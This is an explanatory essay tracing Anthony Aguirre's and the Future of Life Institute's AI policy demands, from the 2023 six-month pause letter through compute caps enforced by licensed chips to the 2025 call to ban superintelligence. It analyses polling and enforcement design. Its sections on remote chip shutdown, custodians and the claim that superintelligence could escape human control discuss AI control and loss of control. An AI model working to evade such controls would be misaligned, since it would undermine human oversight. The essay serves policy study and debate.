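# How Anthony Aguirre's AI policy demands moved from a six-month pause to a ban on superintelligence

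## The March 2023 letter for a six-month pause

Anthony Aguirre is a theoretical physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who also runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. Since 2023 he and FLI have made three public demands for limits on how far companies may go in developing artificial intelligence (AI). In an open letter of March 2023 with many signers, FLI asked AI laboratories to pause their most ambitious training projects for at least six months. In his own essay, first published later that year and rewritten by March 2025, Aguirre argued for lasting legal limits on the computation behind AI systems. In its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which also had many signers, FLI called for a prohibition on AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

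Aguirre trained at Harvard and has worked on the early universe, black holes and the foundations of quantum mechanics. According to Nobel Prize's *Nobel Week Dialogue*, he co-founded the Foundational Questions Institute, which supports basic physics research, in 2006 and FLI in 2014. Aguirre told Filan (2025) on the podcast AXRP that he, the physicist Max Tegmark and a few others started FLI when human-level AI seemed decades away and the subject was "pleasantly abstract". He started the forecasting site Metaculus at the same time. FLI funded technical research on AI safety from 2015 and held meetings that the heads of rival labs still attended together. It had also opposed autonomous weapons and taken positions on nuclear arms, but Aguirre told Filan that those campaigns were "less directly contrary to the aims of the major companies" than the pause letter. He signed the letter as FLI's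 executive director and held that post until at least early 2025. FLI's biography page, Future of Life Institute's *Anthony Aguirre*, now lists him as president and CEO, though the text underneath still has the older title.

### Compute as a measure of capability

Developers train an AI model by having computers process enormous quantities of text or other data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts the data well. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, is called inference. Training and inference both take compute, the amount of calculation the hardware performs. Engineers count compute in FLOP, which are individual arithmetic operations, and measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

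For a language model, a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI left such details out of its report on GPT-4, the model it released on 14 March 2023, as Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, pointed out that month. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, some sixty times the figure for GPT-3. A machine that sustained 10^18 FLOP/s would need about 230 days to do that much arithmetic.

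Up to 2023, more parameters and more text had fairly dependably produced more capable models, which is why people in the field treat training compute as a rough proxy for capability. It is also practical to use, because a lab decides how much compute to buy before training starts but learns what the model can do only afterwards. However, better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed FLOP limit permits stronger systems every year. Training compute also leaves out whatever a model gains from extra computation at inference. Aguirre's later proposals for compute caps have both problems.

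### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called for all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for "at least 6 months". The pause should be public and verifiable and cover "all key actors", according to the letter, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly.

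Nearly every term in that request is loose. "At least" sets a minimum and no maximum. FLI did not say which government should act or what law it should use, propose a penalty for labs that kept training, or explain how anyone would verify a halt. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), a page dated 31 March, does set out a theory of why labs might agree to one. FLI believed that the labs would themselves like to pause but kept going because they feared their competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them at once would remove that fear.

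The six months had a purpose. Labs and outside experts were to write shared safety protocols, with independent auditors to check them, and any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers were meanwhile to help policymakers build a system of governance. The letter has a list of what this needed at a minimum:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large stocks of computing hardware
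- watermarking, to separate real from synthetic material and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

Those governance measures would take most legislatures about a decade. FLI conceded in the FAQ that they "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would help to "channel the political will" for them. Six months was therefore, at best, enough time for only the protocols.

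The letter also sets a condition with no date. FLI wrote that labs should not build powerful systems until people are "confident that their effects will be positive" and believe they can manage the risks. If six months had passed without that confidence, the labs should have stayed stopped under this condition but could have restarted under the headline demand. FLI did not settle the matter, and it cited precedents for both temporary and indefinite halts. Its FAQ cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them. The letter's footnote of technologies on which society has "hit pause" includes human cloning and eugenics, which hardly anyone expects to resume.

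FLI wanted labs to keep making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and robust, and it did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. Under the pause, companies could keep selling products already on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. Labs that were behind could also train models up to GPT-4's level. FLI described the companies it had in mind as "a very small pool of actors".

### Who wrote it, and Aguirre's part

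According to the FAQ, FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signers saw the text only when FLI asked them to sign. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pranksters had added some people who never agreed to sign, after someone shared the letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it. By 5 May FLI had 27,565 signatures, and *Pause Giant AI Experiments* now shows 31,810 online.

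Reporters disagreed about who was behind the letter. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) identified Aguirre as its organizer. The Guardian (2023) instead named Tegmark, then FLI's president, as the organizer, and the headline of Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, called Tegmark the author. The safest description is that the demand was FLI's and that Aguirre endorsed it as a signer and as FLI's executive director.

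He also defended it in the press. UC Santa Cruz's *UCSC in the news* (2023) lists two New York Times articles, on 27 April and 1 May, that quoted him on the dangers of AI. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), in which Aguirre said AI companies admitted the risks but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" they might slow down. He said leaders needed the technical and legal means to stop development when it became dangerous, and that "the steering wheel and brakes don't even exist right now". Speaking to Axios the same week, he responded to the charge that slowing down means losing by saying that a rush to fundamental disruption "is not necessarily a race you want to win".

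### Objections and replies

Some of the criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote, which supports the claim that AI poses profound risks, first cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues warned that large language models absorb the biases of their training text and consume a great deal of energy. On 31 March, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four AI experts had voiced concern after finding their research cited in the letter. In a joint statement, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors agreed with some of FLI's proposals, including watermarking, but argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" adds to the hype around AI and draws attention away from harms for which identifiable companies are already responsible, such as the exploitation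 of workers.

FLI replied in the FAQ that AI could already compete with people at many tasks, that it assumed human-level AI was possible "and sooner than many expected", and that it might be wrong about this. It also listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage as serious present concerns and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. The letter partly reflects this attention to present harms, since its questions begin with propaganda and lost jobs before they reach "nonhuman minds". But a halt to systems stronger than GPT-4 would not address the damage that GPT-4 itself might do.

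Some of the suspicion was about FLI's supporters more than its arguments. Reuters noted that the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI. Popular Science's *There’s a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported experts' unease about the campaign's supporters and about longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI for two decades, did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that it understated the danger and asked for too little, though he thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He also wanted a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, and states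 prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. FLI's FAQ does not answer his criticism; the closest it comes is admitting that governance would take longer than six months. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, did sign the letter.

Some people feared that a pause would let other countries catch up. FLI replied that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is too short for a rival to close the gap. The second argument is reasonable, but it only applies to a short pause. Anyone who wanted to extend the pause or make it permanent would have to rely on the first argument or find a way to bind rivals too.

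It was also unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, liked the idea of a pause but told reporters that "the letter is vague and doesn't take the regulatory problems seriously", according to Alabama Public Radio's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the 'out-of-control' artificial intelligence race* (2023). FLI wrote in its FAQ that most researchers accept the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so a pause "could, for example, apply to training runs exceeding some threshold", but it did not name the threshold. Elsewhere on the same page it restated the demand as a pause on models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test, since a smaller model can be more powerful. And because OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, another lab could not have known exactly where the limit was. The objection that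 the letter was vague seems to have been right, although FLI could have met it by setting a numerical threshold.

Reid Hoffman, whose company Inflection AI was training large models, told Axios that the letter's backers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers whose cooperation they needed.

### March to September 2023

No leading lab announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not respond to requests for comment on the day the letter appeared. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* noted in May that few signatures had come from the leading labs. The signatories do, however, include three research scientists at DeepMind, one of them an FLI co-founder, and the chief executive of Stability AI, which was best known for generating images.

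Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at MIT in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. He did not present this as compliance with the letter, and complained in the same remarks that it lacked technical nuance. Google told its developer conference in May that it was training a new model, Gemini, and reported in December that the largest version outscored GPT-4 on most standard tests. This was the kind of training run FLI had asked labs to stop. Musk, the letter's most famous signer, announced a new AI company, xAI, in July (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). Tegmark told the Guardian in September that executives had not stopped because they were caught in a "race to the bottom", the competitive pressure that a joint commitment was supposed to relieve. He added that he had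 never expected the letter to halt work on more powerful models. Aguirre wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had not paused and "if anything they have sped up".

No government imposed a moratorium either, but governments did respond in other ways. According to Jones (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, the letter prompted twelve members of the European Parliament to call for a global summit on AI and for rules tailored to foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products. Britain scheduled a summit for November, and the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from technology companies. Aguirre told Axios that the commitments were "not nearly up to the task". He had more hope that the British summit would help in "slowing down" development. Axios called this "a subtle reframing" of the six-month goal. He also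 pointed to China, where companies needed official approval before releasing a chatbot, as proof that a state can hold AI products back if it wants to.

FLI's own recommendations had moved in the same direction by then. In its September statement, it asked governments to make companies register large collections of computing hardware and to license the deployment of powerful systems only after their developers had proved them safe, with no end date for either requirement.

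## The essay that proposed a lasting limit on compute, 2023 to 2025

About two months after that statement, Aguirre published his own proposal, which went further. He wanted a legal limit on the compute used to train and run AI systems, low enough to stop anyone from building AI more capable than people, and with no expiry date. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) is the current version of that essay, which he posted on 17 November 2023 as *Close the Gates*, revised twice in 2024, and rewrote and renamed in March 2025. The versions differ a good deal, so it matters which one a critic or supporter is discussing.

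| Version | Title | Limits on compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | *Close the Gates* | First posting of the case for hard limits |
| February 2024 | *Close the Gates* | Caps on training and inference, with the figures left as N and M |
| September 2024 | *Close the Gates* | 10^26 FLOP for training and 10^16 FLOP/s for inference, with licensing |
| March 2025 | *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference, with reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s |

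The early versions use larger units, so the September 2024 caps appear there as 100 yottaFLOP (10^26 operations) and 10 petaFLOP/s (10^16 operations per second). The proposals are Aguirre's alone. He wrote in the acknowledgements that nobody should take the essay as FLI's official position, though in 2025 he added that it was compatible with that position.

### An "indefinite hard limit"

In February 2024 Aguirre called for an "indefinite hard limit" on compute and ended by urging humanity not to develop superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He allowed that people might one day decide to go further, after a worldwide discussion and with strong safety guarantees. Unlike the six-month pause, his limit would stay in place until someone made a successful case for lifting it.

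He chose compute because the only known way to make powerful general AI is to run enormous computations on neural networks. Compute is also scarce and easy to audit, and he compared it to enriched uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all the chips that matter for AI. Only a few firms, such as Nvidia, AMD and Google, design them. If these companies cooperated, a government would not need to watch every programmer.

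Aguirre set out a four-step example of how the limit could come into force. With the figures he supplied in September 2024, it runs as follows:

1. The US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies to stop "indefinitely" any new training run above 10^26 FLOP. The request covers every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses chips made there. Smaller runs and research continue. The US urges other countries to do the same and warns that it may lift its own pause if they refuse.
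2. Within about a year, the US requires companies to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Makers of AI chips must build in controls, so that a large cluster of chips needs regular permission from a remote "custodian" to keep computing. The custodian reports the total compute to a US agency, which checks it against the register.
3. The US, China and any other country that makes advanced chips negotiate a treaty and create a United Nations agency. Signatories impose the same requirements on their own manufacturers, and use export controls to keep high-end hardware from countries that stay out.
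4. The agency and the signatories agree on limits, which then become law in each country. If a developer asks to exceed them, the agency refuses permission and the chips stop. The agency can lower the limit as algorithms improve, or raise it if developers can prove that larger systems are safe.

No compute limit has legal force until the last step. Before that the US has only made a request, and Aguirre admitted that the request might lack a clear enforcement mechanism. He expected most companies to comply anyway, "even if they complain". There is some reason to doubt this, since no leading lab stopped when FLI asked in 2023. But a president, unlike a nonprofit, can use contracts, export rules and the threat of legislation against a company.

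The order of the steps is sensible because the US would build a system for measuring compute while countries were still arguing about the limit, and that system would be useful even if they settled on a different limit. In the 2025 version, Aguirre kept the four steps but dropped the word "indefinitely" from the first and replaced the UN agency with an international one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

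### How the chips would enforce it

A phone maker can lock a stolen phone remotely because the phone contains a secret cryptographic key and accepts only instructions that carry the right signature. Aguirre wants AI chips to work the same way. Each chip would hold a unique key that its owner cannot read or copy, and would run at full capacity only with a valid licence from the custodian. The custodian, which he calls a "governor" in 2025, would by default be the company that sold the chip.

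The licence could be for a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip needs a new one. If the amounts are small, the governor can switch a model off quickly by not renewing the licence. The chip could also have a list of other chips it may connect to. This would limit the size of any cluster, and developers need very fast connections between thousands of chips to train a large model.

The governor can check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a smuggler cannot make a chip seem closer than it is. If the round trip takes a thousandth of a second or less, the chip is at most 150 kilometres away.

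Aguirre suggested sharing the power to license among several custodians so that no one government or company could control everyone's computers. If N of M custodians must sign before a cluster can run, any M − N + 1 of them can shut it down by refusing. With five custodians and four required signatures, for example, any two could stop it.

He thought existing chips already had the hardware for a first version, so manufacturers could add it through software updates. A robust version would need new generations of chips. For some years, therefore, the chips already in data centres, including those in countries outside the treaty, would have the weakest controls.

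### Superintelligence and AGI in the 2025 version

In the 2024 versions of the essay, Aguirre proposed compute caps against all superhuman general-purpose AI. In March 2025 he proposed using the caps to prevent superintelligence, and restraining artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly through liability and licensing.

Aguirre reads the initials AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. Full AGI has all three to a high degree and performs nearly every human intellectual task at or above the level of top experts, a very high threshold that no single person meets. Some familiar systems have only one of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous, GPT-4 is general, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of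 proteins, is highly intelligent at one task. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI and outperforms even large groups of experts working together.

Aguirre thinks no one could control a superintelligence, and compares the attempt to a fern trying to run General Motors. He therefore wants the rule against building one to be as clear as possible. The US and China would each have to decide, for their own reasons, not to build it. An agreement with strong verification would then assure each country that the other wasn't building it either. A compute limit in FLOP suits such an agreement because inspectors can check it.

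A numerical limit on compute suits AGI less well. Compute is a proxy for capability, and capability is a proxy for risk, so a cap would have to be "quite low" to exclude every AGI that could do serious damage. Regulation could make finer distinctions, but it is slow. Aguirre noted that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. He proposed starting with liability, which legislators can clarify sooner.

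His rules would treat building or operating a system with all three properties as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, a legal category that includes the use of explosives. Liability would be strict, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. It would also be joint and several, so the victim could recover all the damages from any one of the companies involved and leave them to divide the bill. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Courts could halt training that endangered the public.

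Developers could return to ordinary liability through a "safe harbor" if they showed that their system was weak, narrow or passive, or that it had sufficient guarantees of safety and control. A system that used less than a tenth of the capped compute could also qualify. Aguirre hoped that most companies would then choose not to build full AGI, because their own leaders would bear the risk.

Aguirre conceded that liability is the wrong tool for preventing a catastrophe. He was plainly right, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case. Under his proposal, a five-tier licensing system would follow. Much of it depends on a safety case, which is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are below an accepted level.

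| Tier | System | Required before training | Required before deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk and human control, with a permanent off switch |
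| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

The rules in the table are less strict than Aguirre's stated position. He wrote that "we must not build AGI" and that humanity must close the gates to it, yet a developer could in principle get a licence for AGI in tier 3. Only systems above the caps are banned outright. In practice the difference may be small for now, because nobody knows how to give the guarantees that tier 3 requires, but AGI would be legal if a regulator accepted weak evidence.

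*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is stricter than Aguirre's. It would put all frontier AI development under a single international body and rely on categorical bans. Aguirre wrote that he would "also endorse that plan" but thought it needed even more political will than his own. He seems to have preferred his plan because it was more achievable, not because he objected to the stricter one in principle.

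### Tool AI

Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI" instead, which stays under human control because it lacks at least one of the three properties or because developers have reliably limited that property. A very capable general system that only answers questions would qualify, and so would a superhuman program for a single scientific task. Several such tools could work together, with people able to follow what passes between them. Aguirre does not claim that tools are harmless, and compares them to a chainsaw as opposed to a pet tiger.

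Aguirre uses "guarantee of control" to mean a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for aircraft. He hoped that mathematical proofs could eventually supply this, for instance by showing that a person can always shut a program down. Programmers can write such proofs today for short programs with simple properties, but nobody can write one for a large neural network.

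The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre acknowledged that pushing one very far tends to raise the others, and that a highly capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. His licensing rules therefore count a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This is prudent, but it shrinks the category of Tool AI, because a developer can often turn a good question-answering model into an agent by giving it software tools and running it in a loop.

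### Why the caps rose

Between September 2024 and March 2025, the training cap rose tenfold and the inference cap 10,000-fold. Aguirre did not explicitly explain either change.

The old training cap was obsolete by then. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model above 10^26 FLOP. To keep the September figure, Aguirre would have had to ask xAI to withdraw an existing system, and he thought it exceedingly difficult to take back a capability once it had spread. He described the new figure of 10^27 as larger than any system yet trained, and said that a higher or lower number might prove justified. He therefore seems to have set the cap more to stay just above existing systems than to estimate where superintelligence begins.

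The inference cap probably changed because of the arrival of reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Aguirre calculated that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s to produce text at the speed of human thought, about a third of the September cap of 10^16. By March 2025 he estimated that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 used roughly 10^20 FLOP/s, the same figure as the new cap, to solve abstract puzzles as fast as a competent person.

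Aguirre calculates that 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips supply about 10^18 FLOP/s, so the old cap corresponds to ten chips and the new one to 100,000.

However, the two inference caps measure slightly different things. In 2024 the cap applied to a single neural network, so a developer could have connected many networks that each complied. Aguirre had warned that such a combination might be superhuman. In 2025 he counted all the computation that could have affected an output, across every network and tool, and divided the compute for each new output by the time since the last one. The cap therefore rose less than 10,000-fold for a system made of many parts.

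Aguirre suggested using the total speed of the cluster to approximate the new definition, but the two can give different results, and a legislature would have to choose between them. If a data centre serves a million separate customers, the exact definition counts each customer's answer separately, and each is far below the cap. Under the approximation, the entire data centre might exceed the cap.

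### Whether a fixed cap would last

Aguirre himself pointed out the main weakness. In image recognition, the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI systems followed the same trend, he wrote, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The effect compounds:

equivalent compute after t years = C × 2.5^t

If the cap were set at 10^27 FLOP, a run at the cap three years later would achieve what originally took about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP. To hold capability constant, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP over those three years, and to roughly 10^25 FLOP after five years, the level at which companies in 2025 only had to file a report.

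A fixed cap would still slow progress a great deal. Epoch AI finds that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Without a cap, that growth and a 2.5-fold annual gain in efficiency would together multiply effective compute nearly 2,000 times in three years. A lab already at the cap would get only the efficiency gain, about sixteenfold. But the cap would not hold progress at any particular level, so Aguirre's plan depends on an agency willing to keep lowering it. Yudkowsky had asked for a falling ceiling from the start.

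Training runs have probably already passed the cap of 10^27 FLOP. The largest run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, half the cap. But companies disclose little, and training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles in about five months. Rough outside estimates for Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos range from 1 to 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, assuming about three months of training on the equivalent of 200,000 H100 chips. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, enough to reach the cap in about six weeks if the chips did useful work 40 per cent of the time.

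Whether Mythos would have broken the rule depends partly on how operations are counted. The estimates count 8-bit operations, which are less precise than 16-bit ones and run twice as fast on an H100. Aguirre proposed 16-bit operations as the standard, with conversion factors for the rest. If a regulator counted each 8-bit operation as half a 16-bit one, the run would be under the cap.

Compute has also become a less dependable guide to capability. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because it focused more on the later stages of training. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall if its experiments are counted, but Aguirre's rules would leave most of those out, since he excludes trial models that people discard. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than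 smaller models such as Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's compute. These differences are small beside the hundredfold gap between Aguirre's reporting threshold and his cap, so compute may still work for coarse distinctions, but it cannot show that a system just under the cap is safe.

The reporting rule would be useful in any case because it would replace guesswork. Developers publish so little that Epoch AI has had to look for models above 10^25 FLOP by checking which ones score as well as models known to be above that level.

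### Enforcement, surveillance and lost benefits

Aguirre argued that hard global limits on computing would need the cooperation of only a handful of companies, rather than worldwide policing, and that ordinary users would hardly notice them. In September 2024 he calculated that a top consumer graphics card was thirty times too slow to reach the inference cap and would take about a thousand years to reach the threshold for registering a training run.

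He admitted that this would not last. Hardware costs were falling by about 30 per cent a year, so a consumer card could reach the old inference cap in a decade. Raising the cap to 10^20 FLOP/s postponed the problem by another 25 years or so. The supply chain is a more pressing concern, because his case for easy enforcement depends on one company making the essential machines and another making most of the chips. A country that learned to do both for itself would escape the hardware controls, and only its own decision not to build superintelligence would then restrain it. Aguirre accepted that the track record of preventing major powers from developing a technology they badly want "isn't great".

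To protect privacy, he proposed that custodians receive only measurements of how much computing a cluster had done, with no access to data or models, and that outsiders be able to inspect the monitoring software. He still expected resistance, and conceded that at the national level the scheme looks a lot like nationalizing computation, since the government would have considerable control over how people use it. He argued that this is safer than a merger of governments with the companies that own the most powerful AI. That comparison is fair if those are the only two choices. For someone who fears the state more than the technology, a switch that can turn off any large computer is a danger in itself, and dividing the keys among several custodians helps only if they are independent of one another.

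Of the drawbacks of a limit, Aguirre found it hardest to dismiss the loss of the good that AGI might do. He argued that people would lose "surprisingly little", because existing systems had barely been put to use and some of the most valuable ones are small. AlphaFold, for example, took about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4. Biologists and doctors with better tools could make great progress without a machine that replaces them. But he acknowledged that cures for diseases would take longer and called this "a real cost".

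He then argued that if humanity waits until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still get the benefits, whereas a disaster cannot be undone. But people who die during the wait from diseases that AGI might have cured would get nothing. How much this objection matters depends on how likely a disaster is and how long the wait would be, and Aguirre did not estimate the length of the wait.

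## The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, seven months after Aguirre rewrote his essay, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in place at least until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". An introductory paragraph sets the threshold for superintelligence at "essentially all cognitive tasks". Fortune (2025) reported that FLI wrote and circulated the text, so the demand is FLI's, although Aguirre promoted it as executive director.

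Both conditions must be met before the ban can be lifted, and the wording "not lifted before" would let a government keep the ban even after that. Scientists would have to agree both that a safe method exists and that the people building the system will use it, because the statement says "will be done" rather than "can be done".

### What the Statement leaves out

Aguirre's essay set out numerical limits on compute, a licensing scheme and a plan for enforcing the limits through the chips. The Statement has none of these, and it gives no government or agency the job of enforcing the ban. It does not specify whose opinions count towards the scientific consensus or how broad that consensus must be, and public buy-in could mean anything from a favourable poll to a referendum.

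The Statement also omits AGI. Aguirre had written that "we must not build AGI", but the Statement allows a company to build a system that matches top experts at everything, as long as it does not significantly outperform them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly talking of AGI's arrival. A government that had adopted the Statement word for word would have had no grounds to intervene over AGI alone.

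Some of the press missed the distinction between AGI and superintelligence. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported that the signers wanted to suspend work on AGI, but the sentence it quoted as evidence was about superintelligence. FLI also loosened the definition in its launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026. The release defined superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A system that beat everyone at two-thirds of tasks would meet that definition but not the one in the Statement.

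### The signers

On launch day, AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers, and Fortune reported more than 1,000. By the end of the month, almost 65,000 people had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. The latest count, from July 2026, is 71,390, including 5,000 people who signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. About nine in ten of the signatures therefore date from the first ten days.

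The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that in 2023 organized a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and eight Nobel laureates. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, both signed. Other signers include the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the Pope's adviser on AI, two American evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and Meghan, and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

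The signers had different reasons for supporting the Statement. Tegmark, who spoke to many of the early signers, said that Mullen saw loss of control as a threat to national security, Bannon worried about workers living on handouts, and the clergy worried about human dignity. This range of motives made the Statement politically impressive, but it also means the signers might disagree about what "safely" requires.

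Aguirre's comments in the press release were about consent. He said many people want powerful AI tools, but that the companies' race towards AI "designed to replace people" is "wildly out of step with what the public wants". He added, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." He said FLI had asked, and that people thought it unacceptable. FLI's respondents were 2,000 American adults.

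### What the poll found

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed them online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) includes the descriptions that respondents read first. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the Statement's definition. The description mentioned both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and respondents rated lists of each.

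They then said whether and how such AI should be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 per cent thought it should never be developed, and another 34 per cent thought it should be developed only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. FLI added these to get its headline figure of 64 per cent. The pollster classed 16 per cent as ambiguous, and a further 16 per cent wanted development to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

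According to Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), only 5 per cent of respondents chose "as quickly as possible". FLI called this group supporters of the status quo, and Tegmark used the figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But his 95 per cent includes the ambiguous group and the roughly 11 per cent who were content with normal business processes, a position that is arguably closer to the status quo. On another question, 39 per cent of the people who knew least about AI supported "unrestricted development". People with that level of knowledge made up 15 per cent of the sample, so the supporters among them alone were about 6 per cent of all respondents.

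Still, 73 per cent of respondents backed slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent backed an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Opposition to building superhuman AI under current conditions was 72 per cent among people who knew more about AI and 49 per cent among those who knew least. However, respondents could support several approaches, and regulating AI "like software", which most countries regulate lightly, was more popular than the pause. The poll does not show which of the two people who supported both would prefer.

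The poll is therefore good evidence that most American adults did not want anyone to build superintelligence before showing that it is safe. It is weaker evidence that they wanted a legal ban, because the question behind the headline figure asked what should be developed, not what the law should forbid. FLI came closer to asking about the law in February 2026, when it gave 1,004 likely voters pairs of opposing statements. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of them wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Neither poll covered anyone outside the United States.

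### One training run under four rules

Suppose a company plans a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 25 times outside estimates of GPT-4's training compute. Whether the run would be allowed depends on which of Aguirre's demands is in force.

| Rule | Does the run stop? | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 letter | Almost certainly, for at least six months | Labs may not train systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | How to measure power, and when the pause ends |
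| September 2024 cap | Yes | The limit is 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the planned run | Whether companies comply before the cap becomes law |
| March 2025 cap | No, on compute alone | The run is half the limit of 10^27 FLOP, but the company must report it | Whether the system would be AGI, which needs government approval before training |
| October 2025 Statement | Probably not | The ban covers only superintelligence | Whether the run counts as developing superintelligence, and who decides |

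Under the March 2025 version, the company would also lose one way to avoid strict liability, because the run is larger than a tenth of the cap.

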